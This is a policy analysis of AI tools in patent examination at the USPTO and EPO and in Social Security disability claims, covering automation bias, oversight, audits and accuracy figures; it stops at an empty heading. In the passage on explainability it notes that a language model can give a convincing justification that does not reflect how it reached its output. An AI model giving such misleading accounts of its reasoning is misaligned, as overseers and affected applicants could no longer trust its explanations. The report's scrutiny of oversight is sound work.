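Software that drafts office actions can assist examiners or replace them, and the office's June 2025 request to vendors illustrates both. *USPTO Hour* (Holcombe, Vidovich and colleagues, 2025), a slide presentation, outlined two drafting tools. One would turn the examiner's analysis and brief notes on the prior art into a complete office action, so the examiner would make the judgement before the software wrote it up. The other would analyse the application and draft objections to its form and rejections for ineligibility or inadequate description, so the examiner would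 be reviewing a judgement the software had already made.

### The examiner's legal authority

Section 131 of the US patent statute requires the Director of the patent office to "cause an examination to be made" of each application and to issue a patent if the examination shows that the applicant appears entitled to one. The section doesn't define an examination or specify who must carry it out. The examiner's role therefore seems to depend largely on how the Director delegates the work, although federal rules on high-impact AI may impose separate requirements.

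The office controls that delegation through signatory authority, the power to sign an office action or an allowance on its behalf. Primary examiners have full authority and can sign nearly all their own work. Examiners with partial authority can sign most first actions but need a primary examiner's signature to allow an application or issue a final rejection. New examiners need a more senior colleague to review and sign everything. They earn authority through trial periods in which the office checks samples of their work.

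Under these rules, a primary examiner reviews a junior examiner's work before it reaches the applicant, but mostly sees only the finished document. If the junior examiner accepted an AI draft without checking it, the primary examiner receives a well-written argument and can't tell how much thought went into it. The primary examiner would have to open the cited documents to find a mistake in the prior art analysis, and search again to find an omission.

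Examiners also learn to spot such mistakes by drafting. A new examiner who has mostly edited AI drafts may have much less basis for doubting a machine's comparison of claims with prior art than one who has compared hundreds of claims by hand. That new examiner will eventually become a primary examiner who signs other examiners' work.

Supervisors' quality reviews are a weaker safeguard, because they cover only a few of each examiner's actions a year and happen after the office has sent the actions out. In its 2025 audit, GAO recommended that the office change its guidance to address the limitations of these reviews.

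### Testing the four guardrails

Officials and others at the April webinar described four guardrails as "not negotiable", according to Snell & Wilmer:

1. Examiners remain the authors of record and final decision-makers.
2. Every AI suggestion can be traced to specific sources.
3. The tool runs in a secure, authorised environment.
4. The system is explainable, and auditors can check it.

The first matters most and is the hardest to verify. The office says examiners would be able to edit all AI output, but an examiner can sign a draft without changing a word. Counting edits doesn't show how carefully examiners review the drafts. Suppose software drafts 200 office actions, 20 of which contain a legal error. One examiner finds and corrects all 20. Another rewords 20 drafts at random and happens to correct two of the errors. Both have changed 10% of the drafts. A draft may go unedited because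 it was right or because the examiner didn't check it.

The office could learn more by planting known errors in drafts during a pilot and counting how many of those errors examiners correct. It could also have examiners record a conclusion on each claim before they see the draft. If examiners often abandoned a correct conclusion for the draft's incorrect one, that would be strong evidence of automation bias. Records of which documents examiners opened, and for how long, would be useful but less conclusive, because an examiner can open a document and only skim it.

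Links to sources protect against invented citations. If a draft cites a 1957 publication as describing a cloth top, the examiner can follow the link and check. But the link doesn't establish that the passage supports the draft, and there is no link to a document or paragraph that the software missed. A reviewer could test for misread passages by checking a random sample of citations. To test for omissions, the reviewer would have to compare the draft with the work of an examiner who read the whole file without seeing the draft.

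The secure environment protects inventors, whose applications are normally confidential for 18 months after filing and would be valuable to competitors. It has little to do with whether decisions are correct. Mondaq lists contractual limits on what vendors may do with the office's data, restrictions on who can see it, and the use of commercial tools that have passed the federal government's security review. Auditors can check these protections directly, so the secure environment is the easiest guardrail to enforce.

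The fourth guardrail combines two requirements. An auditor can use logs and version records to reconstruct which model produced a draft and what the examiner asked for. Explaining why the model produced that draft is much harder, because a language model can give a convincing justification that doesn't reflect how it reached its output.

The wording of an examiner's prompt could affect the answer as much as the model does. Mondaq warns that asking how to reject a claim can produce a completely different answer from asking whether to reject it. A log that kept only the finished draft would not show which question the examiner asked. If the office wrote one standard prompt for all examiners, any slant in its wording would affect thousands of applications in the same direction, but auditors would also detect it more easily.

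The proposed tool would also display confidence indicators beside its suggestions. These help only if they match how often the suggestions are correct. For example, about 90 of every 100 suggestions marked as 90% certain should be correct. If the tool is overconfident, examiners who rely on the indicators would skip the checks they most need to make.

### Evidence for wider use

For the year after April 2026, the office planned narrow pilots in isolated environments, designed by examiners. Schindler, then deputy commissioner, promised to deploy only tools that demonstrably help examiners produce clearer, faster and more defensible work. Snell & Wilmer reports that the office would not expand any tool without clear evidence of better quality, and lists the measures it would use:

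- time saved on routine assembly of documents and text
- clarity of first office actions
- changes in how often applicants reply after a final rejection or pay for another round of examination
- examiners' satisfaction with the tool

None of these directly measures whether the decision was right. An examiner who accepts a bad draft saves as much time as one who quickly confirms a good one. Fewer extra rounds could mean that a clear first action helped the applicant fix the claims, or that the examiner allowed overly broad claims, leaving the applicant no reason to ask for another round.

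The office already has a better measure in its random quality reviews. It could assign applications at random to examiners with or without the tool, and have reviewers assess both groups without knowing which examiners had it.

The office's record gives some reason for doubt about the promised evidence. GAO found that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of 14 earlier pilots to inform decisions about expanding them. In 2021 the office also changed examiners' appraisals to emphasise quality, but it did not later check whether quality improved. Schindler was promoting AI agents by October 2026, about halfway through the year set aside for the new pilots.

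### What examiners and applicants expect

USPTO leaders expect the tools to give examiners more time to think. In Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025), one official said "augmented intelligence" was the better term for this reason. Stephens likewise said that "the examiner leads, and AI is a supportive assistant". If software assembled the routine parts of an office action, an examiner could spend the hours saved on the most important prior art.

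Examiners may not be able to spend those hours on the same application. IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025) reports that in six focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, most said their appraisals still depended more on production quotas than on thorough searches or sound legal analysis. Such quotas give an examiner who saves two hours a strong incentive to start the next application.

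GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, an audit published in November 2026, found that the office was now requiring examiners to review more applications, had cut their training and had expanded AI search to reduce the backlog. The examiners' union, former officials and others told the auditors that this approach might not be sustainable and could contribute to high attrition. Examiners and others also warned that the approach could reduce the quality of examination. These criticisms concern the whole effort to cut the backlog, not Scout or the summaries in particular.

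Attrition rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. If experienced examiners leave, the office loses the people best able to catch errors in a draft. GAO calculated that the office is unlikely to reach its backlog target of under 599,000 applications before 2031 unless attrition falls.

Patent lawyers disagree about how the tools will affect applicants. Snell & Wilmer expects clearer first office actions with better citations, which should reduce unnecessary argument. Lawyers may have to find the software's errors themselves, at their clients' expense, according to an article on Mondaq. One commenter on IPWatchdog complained that the office had disclosed far too little about how it uses AI internally. Without that information, a lawyer who receives a strange rejection can't tell whether it reflects an examiner's considered view or a draft that nobody checked. The lawyer can still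 challenge the reasons, and an unsound rejection may be withdrawn after a reply or reversed on appeal.

A patent lawyer writing in The Legal 500's *Patent Office Is About To Take Away Your Most Valuable Free Option* (2026) doubts that the office will reach Schindler's one-year target across the board, but thinks that even two years would change how companies use the system. Many treat a pending application as an option, adjusting its claims as they see what competitors build. However, GAO found that the average wait for a final decision grew by 11% between January 2025 and August 2026.

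If the office did reach one year, some patents would issue before their applications became public, because publication normally comes 18 months after filing. The Legal 500 article describes this as a danger for competitors, who would have no warning of the patent. Outsiders also couldn't send the office prior art against an application they didn't know existed, which would remove a check on the examiner.

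## AI at the European and Japanese patent offices

The European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents under the European Patent Convention, a treaty separate from European Union law. Its staff use AI at most stages, from classifying new applications to writing the minutes of hearings. A US examiner with full authority can sign a grant alone, but the convention calls for three examiners.

In its AI policy, the EPO (2025) promises that humans will take all final decisions. It also foresees that AI could "automate considerable parts of the search". The two statements are compatible, but the people making those decisions can only weigh the documents the search has found.

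### Classification

The European Patent Office (EPO) fully classified 582,713 documents under the Cooperative Patent Classification in 2025, according to its quality report for that year. An AI model suggests the classification symbols, and since September 2025 a large language model has added a plain-English explanation with supporting passages. The passages make a suggestion easier to check, but the explanation seems to come from a different model, so it may not reflect how the first model chose the symbol.

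At the EPO, software completes the classification of some documents without a final check by an authorised classifier. *AI and Quality*, a June 2025 set of slides from the EPO's elected Staff Committee, describes this procedure, called AI-autoclose. Another patent office, or someone without authority to settle the classification, first assigns classification symbols to the document. The software then compares them with its own suggestions and closes the file if they match under certain conditions.

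A match is strong evidence that a symbol is right only if the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose the AI and the outside classifier each choose the right symbol for 90% of documents. If their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over ten wrong symbols, they agree on a wrong one about once in 1,000 documents. If misleading wording leads both to the same wrong symbol in 5% of documents, about one in 18 automatically closed files is wrong. The AI learns from earlier human classifications, so some shared mistakes are likely.

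The EPO's strategic plan for 2028 aims for 90% of classification tasks to need no human classification, up from 46% when the committee presented its slides. The committee had polled 247 *gérants*, the staff who look after parts of the classification scheme, and found that 167 were dissatisfied with the quality of AI-autoclose, 33 were satisfied and 47 did not know the procedure existed. The committee opposes the programme and ran the poll itself, so the results are weak evidence of the true error rate, but the 47 who did not know about the procedure could hardly have been watching for its mistakes.

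In its *Digital Transformation Report 2025*, the EPO estimates that AI classification saved the work of 32 full-time employees that year. Its main published measure for classifying prior art is punctuality (85% on time), reported without an error rate. The staff committee also worries that if people classify only 10% of documents, the model may be trained on too few fresh examples to keep up with new technology.

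AI-generated symbols also determine which technical area receives a new application. The EPO puts the quality of this routing at 91% without explaining how it measures quality.

### PreSearch and machine translation

PreSearch is EPO software that looks for prior art before the examiner starts the main search. It gives its results to the examiner, whereas the US office's similar automated search pilot sent them to the applicant. In 2025 the EPO added a language model that writes refined queries. Another new feature builds queries from passages that refer to the drawings. The US tool, SimSearch, has been criticized for ignoring figures, and this feature partly avoids that problem, but only if the text explains what the drawing shows. Unlike SimSearch, PreSearch also covers some non-patent literature. Just over 28% of EPO search reports cited such literature in 2025.

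The EPO reports that PreSearch accuracy "reached approx. 72% in 80 viewed documents" but doesn't define accuracy. It probably means a form of recall rather than precision, because 72% precision would make about 58 of the 80 documents relevant, far more than examiners normally cite. The first 80 results might include 72% of all the documents that end up in search reports, or at least one such document for 72% of applications.

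Those two readings can give different results. If PreSearch found all nine documents cited against one application and missed the only document cited against another, it would score 90% on the first measure and 50% on the second. Neither measure would count documents that both the software and the examiner missed. If examiners see the PreSearch results before they search, they are more likely to cite documents from that list, which would raise the score.

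Machine translation affects the evidence examiners rely on. The EPO works in English, French and German, but 20.3% of its search reports in 2025 cited a potentially damaging Chinese, Japanese or Korean patent document with no counterpart in those languages. When examiners can't readily understand such a document, the office produces a machine translation and shares it with the applicant. The applicant has reason to look for translation errors that make the document seem more damaging than it is. An error that makes a damaging document look harmless is harder to catch, because the examiner may never cite the document. The EPO's account of its searches includes no translation error rate.

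### Summaries, drafts and minutes

In 2025 the EPO piloted an AI assistant that answers examiners' questions about an application file. Like the tools planned in the US, it can summarise the application and compare it with prior art. It can also check amendments.

A separate drafting tool reuses the notes and passages that the examiner marked during the search. According to epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*, the office also planned a pilot for early 2026 in which AI would suggest standard wording and "basic legal reasoning" for office actions.

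The EPO's policy requires staff to verify AI-generated information wherever possible and forbids them to use AI-generated content in the office's papers "without modification". But as with the US drafts, an edit doesn't prove that the examiner checked the text.

The EPO's most advanced use of AI drafting is writing the minutes of hearings. From May 2025, software transcribed hearings in selected cases and drafted the minutes for examiners to correct. The EPO estimates that this saved 15 days of examiners' time across about 150 hearings in 2025, or roughly a tenth of a day per hearing. Minute writers reported a 35% time saving, according to the EPO's account of a meeting with users. The office has since extended the method to most of its hearings.

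The EPO deletes the recording once it has sent out the minutes, according to its *Minutes of oral proceedings to be prepared with the assistance of AI*. A party who later disputes the minutes therefore can't compare them with the audio. The examiners who attended can still correct a mistake, but only if they remember what was said.

### What three examiners add

Under the EPO's *Article 18 Examining Divisions*, an examining division consists of three technically qualified examiners. It can add a legally qualified examiner if the case requires it, and the chair's vote settles a tie. But one member generally handles the examination until the division takes a decision. Under the EPO's *Guidelines for Procedural Aspects of Substantive Examination*, this "first member" does all the substantive work until the case is ready for grant, refusal or a hearing. The other two might not look at the case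 closely until the first has formed a view.

In November 2023 the EPO began doing part of the examining division's review earlier. All three members and their line manager now review each search report and its accompanying written opinion before the applicant receives them. In 2025 the office also pressed first members to consult their colleagues before or during the search.

Consulting a colleague early protects better against missing a relevant document than asking one to review the finished report. The colleague can suggest another database or a search term that the first member hadn't considered. If the other members read only the finished report, they see just the documents that the search found, so all three can miss the same one.

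The EPO's internal auditors measure what the division missed by checking a random sample of files after the examiners and the manager have finished, but before the office sends anything out. The EPO reported that auditors found more relevant prior art in 4% of the searches they checked in 2023 and 2.8% in 2025. The improvement coincided with the new review procedure and with upgrades to the search software, so it's not clear which helped. The office also switched from 12-month to 24-month averages in 2025, and it warns against direct comparison with earlier years.

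Auditors found no problem affecting validity in 88.8% of the proposed grants they checked in 2025, up from 84.6% in 2022. In about one case in nine, three examiners and a manager had all accepted a patent with a potentially serious defect. The examiners had misjudged novelty or inventive step (the European term for non-obviousness) in 6.6% of cases, against a target of under 5%. These audits don't show how much the second and third examiners contribute. To measure that, the office would have to record how often they change the first examiner's conclusion.

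### Signatures and automatic notices

The EPO's *Rule 113 Signature, name, seal* requires every decision, summons, notice and communication to carry the signature and name of the employee responsible. If the employee produces the document using a computer, a seal may replace the signature. If a computer produces the document automatically, the office may omit the employee's name as well.

The EPO's Boards of Appeal enforce the rule strictly. In *J 0016/17* (2018), they found a decision defective because it didn't name the person responsible. They held that names and signatures are essential because they identify who made a decision and show that those people accept full responsibility for its content.

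In a later case, T 572/19, one of the people deciding a challenge to a granted patent did not sign the decision. She had agreed to the reasons by email, and the chair later signed for her. The judges still held the decision invalid, according to the EPO's *Signatures on a decision under Rule 113 EPC*. They required an "unbroken chain of manifest personal responsibility" that covered the written reasons as well as the outcome.

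By that standard, an examiner who signs a refusal drafted by AI takes responsibility for every argument in it, even those the examiner did not check. The rule allowing automatic documents probably does not let the office grant or refuse patents without examiners, because Article 18 separately assigns those decisions to a division. In T 989/19, the judges relied on that article to require all three members of the division to sign.

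The European Patent Office (EPO) uses automation for routine matters. Software sends most notices telling applicants that the office considers their application withdrawn, and closes more than half of finished files without a clerk. The EPO says it also grants or rejects "certain requests" automatically. The EPO Staff Committee argues that automated losses of rights, such as those for unpaid fees, already contradict the promise that humans take all final decisions.

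The committee's concern is reasonable because an applicant can lose a patent application this way. But software can check whether a payment was missed, and the applicant receives a notice and has a strong reason to object if it is wrong. Automatic rejections of requests are harder to assess because the EPO doesn't specify which requests it means.

### Production targets

Staff representatives were complaining about time pressure long before the office had language models. *Good Enough?* (Techrights, 2018), a staff union paper, cites a March 2017 warning that examiners no longer had enough time to find the relevant prior art, and describes concern that managers were interfering in the work of examining divisions. Klos (2024) reports that staff representatives later asked the office's governing body to reduce production demands. The dispute continued into 2026, when the union published a guide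 for examiners whose managers called them to individual meetings about production during industrial action, according to Techrights (2026).

The EPO Staff Committee expects AI to make the problem worse. It argues that because performance assessments still weigh speed heavily, examiners have a strong incentive to reuse AI results without reviewing them critically and to move the case towards grant. The same incentive could weaken the three-person check, because a second member who reopens the search still has their own cases to finish. The line manager also reviews the case, but managers are responsible for keeping work on time too.

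The staff representatives are in a dispute over pay as well as workload, and their documents don't test whether examiners under pressure make more mistakes. The EPO can point to better audit results and to a survey in which 80% of users rated its searches good or very good. However, many of those users are applicants, who have little reason to complain about a wrongly granted patent. An industry group, the Industry Patent Quality Charter, shares the staff's concern and has called on the office to improve the quality of its grants.

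### Published accuracy figures

The EPO publishes more than the US office about the performance of its search software, but neither gives enough to judge it.

| Measure | EPO | USPTO |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the search tool | No figure in its 2025 reporting on search | No figure in its notices on SimSearch |
| Recall of the search tool | 72% "accuracy" in 80 documents, possibly a form of recall | No figure in its notices on SimSearch |
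| Examiners' acceptance | No figure for PreSearch; 13% of those in the staff poll were satisfied with AI-autoclose | 36% of surveyed users were satisfied with SimSearch |
| Quality of grants | 88.8% of audited files had no finding affecting validity in 2025 | 84% of patents met all four legal requirements in fiscal year 2023 |

The two offices apply different laws and count errors differently, so the last row does not show that European patents are better. It also does not isolate the effect of AI. The EPO could learn more from its existing audits by checking, whenever auditors find closer prior art, whether PreSearch had listed it. This would separate the documents that the software missed from those that the examiners overlooked.

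The Japan Patent Office published an action plan for AI in 2017, with trials in areas including patent classification, prior art search and trademark image search. A fair comparison with the other two offices would require the trials' error rates, how the office measured them, and which tools it adopted or dropped.

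## Social Security disability claims: sorting cases, reading records and checking drafts

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) was using predictive software on disability claims more than a decade before patent examiners had SimSearch. One of its tools sorts new claims, another finds evidence in medical records, and a third checks judges' draft decisions for errors. A fourth leads disability examiners through the five-step disability test and writes up the result. An official decides every claim, but that official's chance of catching a mistake varies greatly among the four tools.

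### Quick Disability Determinations

Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) is a predictive model that screens new applications for claims that are very likely to succeed and easy to document. SSA tested it in the Boston region in 2006 and extended it nationwide in February 2008, according to *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, a statistical note from the agency's research office (Koudou and Dely, 2022).

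The model scores each claim from the application form, so it makes its prediction before anyone at the state agency has read the medical records. SSA derived the scoring from the forms of millions of earlier applicants, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), a report by a panel of disability and technology specialists.

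SSA controls the threshold by setting a target for the share of claims selected. The target was 3.8% in fiscal year 2009 and rose in steps to a permanent 6.5% in 2015. Selection therefore depends partly on how many claims the agency wants to fast-track, and it may once have depended on where the claimant lived as well. For *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012), auditors from SSA's Office of the Inspector General looked for claims with similar scores that might have qualified at one state agency but not at another.

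The state agency must assign a selected claim within one working day to an adjudicator with experience of priority cases. The adjudicator applies the same legal test as in any other claim, and the score doesn't count as evidence. The Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), the regulation that governs the process, allows the adjudicator to use the fast track only to grant a claim in full. If the evidence doesn't support a full grant, or the adjudicator and the medical consultant can't agree, the claim returns to the ordinary procedure.

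Koudou and Dely compared selected claims with the rest:

| | QDD claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims, fiscal year 2020 | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| Median processing time, 2020 | 13 days | 100 days |
| Mean processing time, 2020 | 27 days | 113 days |
| Decided within 10 days, 2020 | 45.5% | 1.2% |
| Adults who applied in 2015, won benefits and died within a year of applying | 32.1% | 4.5% |

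The death rates are the best argument for the model. Almost a third of the adults it selected whose claims were approved died within a year of applying, so a three-month wait would have used up much of their remaining time.

The available figures on how many selected claims succeed are old. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009) found that state agencies had allowed 537 of 575 sampled QDD claims, or 93%. The office's later review, *Status of Compassionate Allowance and Quick Disability Determination Expedited Cases* (2016), reports almost the same rate, 793 of 850, but it includes claims from a second fast track, Compassionate Allowances, and reuses samples from earlier audits, so it probably counts many of the same claims again. SSA has raised the share of claims it selects since 2009, which would tend to bring in less certain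 claims, but it has also refined the model.

A 93% success rate is a precision of 0.93. The model's recall, the share of all successful claims that it selects, is far lower, at roughly 17%. State agencies allowed 38.3% of initial claims in fiscal year 2024, according to *FY2024 Allowance Rates* (2024), circulated by NOSSCR, the trade association for claimants' representatives. At that rate, about 383 of every 1,000 claims would succeed. The model would select about 71 of the 1,000, and about 66 of those would succeed, which is 17% of the 383. This estimate is rough because its three inputs come from different years.

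Low recall would ruin a patent search, but here it means that most people who qualify go through the ordinary process. On the same figures, about 317 of the 929 claims not selected would also succeed, so an examiner who assumed that unselected claims were weak would be wrong about a third of the time.

### Predicting grants and predicting refusals

QDD can make two kinds of mistake, neither of which leads directly to a refusal. It can select a weak claim, which the examiner spends some time on before sending it back to the ordinary queue. It can also miss a strong claim, so that the claimant waits as long as most other people do.

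A model that flagged likely refusals could do much more harm with the same error rate. An examiner who opens a claim already marked as weak may stop asking for records sooner or give less weight to an ambiguous one. The refusal notice would give medical and vocational reasons, so the claimant could not tell that the flag had influenced the decision. Some claimants would not appeal, and any errors in their cases would never be recorded.

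SSA uses one model that can lead to people losing benefits. Its continuing disability review model flags beneficiaries whose health has most likely improved, so that staff can review whether they still qualify. By law, SSA has to show medical improvement before it stops payments. Even so, experts cited by the National Academy of Social Insurance estimated that 71.6% of appealed decisions to end disabled workers' benefits in fiscal year 2015 were overturned at the first appeal. That figure doesn't separate cases the model had flagged from others.

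A prediction about denials can also help claimants. SSA has models that flag decisions likely to be wrong, including denials, for quality reviewers, so the flag prompts an official to question a denial. The risk depends on how officials use a prediction as well as on what it predicts.

QDD affects even the people it doesn't select, because others go ahead of them. In a hypothetical office that receives and decides 100 claims a day, every claimant waits 100 days. If the office starts deciding seven of each day's claims immediately but still decides only 100 a day, the average wait stays at 100 days, and the other 93 claimants wait about 107.5 days (100 ÷ 0.93). Most people would accept that delay for the sake of applicants who are dying. The delay would be harder to justify if the fast track grew to 30% of claims and everyone else had to wait about 143 days.

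The model is also more likely to select people whose illness is easy to document. SSA commissioned the research firm Abt Associates to look for bias in QDD. According to the task force, Abt found that most selected cases involved cancer and that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented, but it didn't reach a firm conclusion about bias. Part of the gap could be due to different rates of illness or to unequal access to doctors, since a person who can't afford treatment has fewer records and a less convincing application form.

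The task force points out that disability benefits are a legal entitlement, so a quick award to one person doesn't stop another from receiving benefits. It considers it unfair to leave difficult claims for months or years, and it wants SSA to use the time that automation saves to help people with thin files, which QDD's design doesn't guarantee.

The flag also helps only if staff act on it. In August 2024 SSA's inspector general reported on 180 applications that could have qualified as priority cases, including QDD claims. According to Government Executive's *Lack of timeframes and follow-ups led Social Security to delay some priority* (2024), the agency had correctly identified and processed 96% of them, but its monitoring missed some of the rest, which took months longer than they should have.

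### IMAGEN and long medical files

QDD sorts claims before anyone reads the medical evidence. IMAGEN, short for Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation, helps with reading that evidence. One person's records can exceed 1,000 pages, and about 80% of the material has no fixed structure that a database could use. A study cited by the National Academy of Social Insurance estimated that about half the text in such records repeats text from earlier visits.

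IMAGEN uses natural language processing, software that analyses ordinary written text, to turn the records into data that an examiner can search and display. It also uses predictive analytics to highlight important evidence. Some state examiners use it for new claims, reconsiderations and reviews of people already receiving benefits. SSA's inventory of AI systems describes IMAGEN as a foundation for "machine-based decisional guidance", which suggests that the agency may eventually want the tool to recommend findings.

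In the earlier example of the shop assistant, an examiner could search for the word "stand" and find the note about her two-hour limit on standing. A language tool should find the note even if the specialist wrote that she "needs to get off her feet by mid-morning". But if the note is a poor scan of handwriting, the conversion to text may garble it, and then neither search would work.

SSA tells users that IMAGEN's output is a starting point for their analysis and that they are responsible for its accuracy. As with the patent tools, users can easily check what the software highlights but not what it misses.

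The task force warns that a tool could lead examiners to deny claims even if SSA restricted it to finding evidence that supports a grant. When the tool finds nothing, an examiner may infer that no such evidence exists. This danger is less obvious because the restriction seems safe for the same reason that QDD does.

This inference could be persuasive. In a hypothetical group of 100 claimants, 40 qualify. The tool finds supporting evidence for 32 of them and never produces a false finding. It returns nothing for the other 68, eight of whom qualify. An examiner who denied all 68 would be right in 88% of those cases and would probably come to trust the tool, but would have refused a fifth of the people entitled to benefits.

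The task force's report gives no error rate or time saving for IMAGEN, and the task force's members thought it too early to assume that AI would make examiners more productive. According to the Washington Examiner, SSA has since said that converting medical files to searchable text sped up its work, but SSA made several other changes in the same period. Appeals would be a good test of IMAGEN's accuracy. When a claimant wins on appeal because of a record that was already in the file at the initial stage, SSA could check whether IMAGEN had highlighted it.

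An effective tool could correct a long-standing weakness of the programme. The task force estimates that 48% of initial denials that claimants appeal eventually become awards. Software could pick out some of these claims at the start, or detect that a file lacks a test result and prompt the examiner to request it. That would extend QDD's approach to claims that currently fail the first time. The software would probably work better for some conditions than others. Medical experts have warned that developers have produced fewer tools for mental health because those claims are harder to assess, and no reading tool can extract much from the file of someone who rarely sees a doctor.

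### Medical records written with AI

Doctors have begun to use AI to write the records that SSA relies on. A common type of software drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor then corrects and signs it. In April 2026 SSA sponsored a two-day National Academies workshop on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security* (2026). Its agenda included how the agency could recognise a record that AI had created or altered, what such software might leave out, and whether people could use it to commit disability fraud.

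Omissions matter here because clinical notes and disability claims serve different purposes. A doctor treating a painful knee mainly needs the diagnosis and treatment plan, while a disability examiner needs to know how long the patient can stand. If the patient mentions that she has to sit down every half hour, drafting software might leave the remark out of the note as small talk, and a busy doctor might not notice the omission.

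An examiner can catch a bad summary by checking it against the original record, but this check won't show that the record itself is incomplete, because the summary would still match the note. Only the patient or the doctor could say what was missing, and the patient might not see the note until after a refusal. SSA can arrange its own medical examination, but the examiner has less reason to order one when the note is fluent and looks complete.

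The opposite error is also possible. When software copies a sentence from one visit's notes to the next, examiners or their software could mistake an old limitation recorded by one doctor for a current one that several doctors have confirmed. The estimate of duplicated text suggests that copying was already common before AI drafting.

SSA can't solve this by rejecting records written with AI. As more doctors adopt the software, that would penalise claimants for a choice their doctors made. Detecting AI text wouldn't help much either, because it doesn't show whether the doctor checked the note carefully or signed it unread.

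### Insight and draft hearing decisions

Insight works at the hearing stage, where administrative law judges decide claims that state agencies have refused. It analyses a draft decision together with other data from the case. It alerts the judge or staff to possible problems, such as weak or inconsistent reasoning, and offers relevant reference material. SSA's Appeals Council also uses it when reviewing judges' decisions.

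Insight checks a draft decision after a person has reasoned through the case. This order avoids much of the problem with AI drafts at the patent office, where an examiner may start from the software's conclusion. A judge who has already heard the claimant and reached a view can compare an alert with the draft and dismiss it if it's wrong. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, and if Insight misses an error, the decision is no worse than it would have been without the software.

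Software can check whether a draft is consistent more easily than whether it is true. If a judge writes in a draft that the shop assistant can stand for only two hours a day, but denies her claim because she could return to a job that requires standing for most of the day, Insight could flag the conflict from the text alone. But if the judge overlooked the specialist's note and wrote that she can stand for six hours, the draft would be consistent but wrong. Insight would probably raise no alert unless its data on the case included the contrary finding.

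Judges and their staff may therefore come to treat a draft without alerts as sound, although the software has checked for only some kinds of error. The Appeals Council uses the same program, which adds to the risk. If a hearing office revises a draft until the alerts disappear, the program will find little when the case reaches the council, and the reviewers there will need some other way to notice what it missed.

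There is still a good case for such a check. Individual judges have historically granted from 10% to 90% of the claims they heard, and federal personnel law limits SSA's power to review a judge's decisions. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance, data analysis has helped narrow the differences, although variation remains. Its report doesn't isolate Insight's contribution and gives no figures for how many alerts are correct or how often judges change a draft in response. An evaluation of Insight should start with those two figures. If most alerts are wrong, judges will learn to ignore even the correct ones.

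SSA told the task force that it might use generative AI to help write determination decisions. Officials would then be checking text that AI helped write, whereas Insight checks text that officials write, and the risks would be the same as with AI drafts at the patent office. Insight could check these drafts for contradictions, but a wrong draft could still pass because language models are good at producing text that doesn't contradict itself.

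### eCAT and the examiner's reasoning

Examiners at the initial stage must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which takes them through the five-step test in a series of screens with required fields. It controls the order of the questions and the options an examiner can choose. It then uses the examiner's answers to produce the Disability Determination Explanation, the agency's official account of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals. eCAT doesn't need AI to do any of this, and it doesn't predict the outcome.

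Eli Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that this control can amount to making policy in secret. He reasons that if the law allows several ways to reason through a case and the software makes one of them impossible or awkward, examiners stop using it. The missing reasoning then never appears in the official explanation, so a court has no cause to ask why the examiner didn't consider it.

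His example is version 9.0 of eCAT. At the fifth step, examiners use the medical-vocational rules, a set of tables that combine a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience. SSA changed the eCAT software, but not the regulation, so that examiners could not inadvertently use one of these rules, number 204.00, to dictate the result of a claim.

The example only weakly supports the argument. SSA described the change as preventing an inadvertent error, and software that blocks a legal mistake makes decisions more lawful. Talbert doesn't show that the change altered any claimant's decision. He concedes that immigration enforcement provides a stronger example. Officials there removed the "release" option from a risk assessment tool, and one study estimated that releases fell by half.

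His concern still applies to any compulsory form, because an examiner can't record a reason that the form has no place for. A claimant's symptoms might vary so much from week to week that no single figure for hours of standing would be accurate. If the screen requires a figure, the examiner will enter one, and the official explanation will look more certain than the examiner was. A free-text box would solve the problem only if examiners had time to use it and later reviewers read what they wrote.

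Talbert would require formal rulemaking only where officials must use the software, where it prevents lawful reasoning across many cases, and where its output becomes part of the record that courts review. In those cases, he wants agencies to publish the main design features and consult the public on major changes. Publication would cost agencies little, and it would let claimants' lawyers notice a missing option, which individual examiners and judges are not well placed to do.

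### How accurate the decisions are

SSA's regulations set state agencies an accuracy target of 97% for initial decisions and a minimum of 90.6%. Accuracy here means the share of cases that SSA doesn't have to send back for more evidence or a corrected decision. A correct decision can therefore count as an error if the file was missing a record it should have included.

State agencies scored 95.8% for quality on 120,000 decisions made without a physician's review, according to *A Quick Look at the Social Security Landscape in 2026* (Albach, 2026), a conference report by a manager at a firm that represents claimants. The score covers only part of the agencies' work. It is above the regulatory minimum and below the target if SSA calculated it the same way as those benchmarks, which the report doesn't make clear.

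Those decisions appear to come from Disability Examiner Decisional Authority, a temporary scheme that the Social Security Administration (SSA) introduced because it had too few medical consultants for the backlog. SSA's *Temporary Instructions* (2025) let qualified examiners grant adult claims based only on physical impairments, without a consultant, from January 2025 to January 2027. Examiners need at least 12 months' experience of deciding such claims. They can't use the authority to refuse a claim or give less than a full award.

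Like QDD, the scheme limits the harm from mistakes because an examiner acting alone can approve a claim but not deny it. It also removes a second reader from claims that software may already have sorted, since it doesn't exclude QDD claims, which examiners had been unable to decide alone since 2018. Once a model has scored a claim from an adult with advanced cancer, a single examiner can now approve it. This is probably worthwhile for someone so ill, though it will likely lead to a small number of awards that a doctor would have questioned.

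The 95.8% score doesn't cover refusals, because the scheme doesn't allow any. SSA's wider quality reviews generally find that state agencies' awards are highly accurate, but the National Academy of Social Insurance points out that the reviewers work from the file the examiner assembled. If nobody requested a decisive hospital record, the reviewer won't see it.

Approval rates also vary by state. In fiscal year 2024, Kentucky allowed 32.7% of initial claims and New Hampshire allowed 48.6%. Research cited by the task force attributes most of the geographic variation in who receives benefits to differences in health and economic circumstances. Some of it may still reflect local habits, such as how often an agency orders medical examinations. A model trained on past decisions would learn those habits along with the law.

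### The backlog, staff cuts and access

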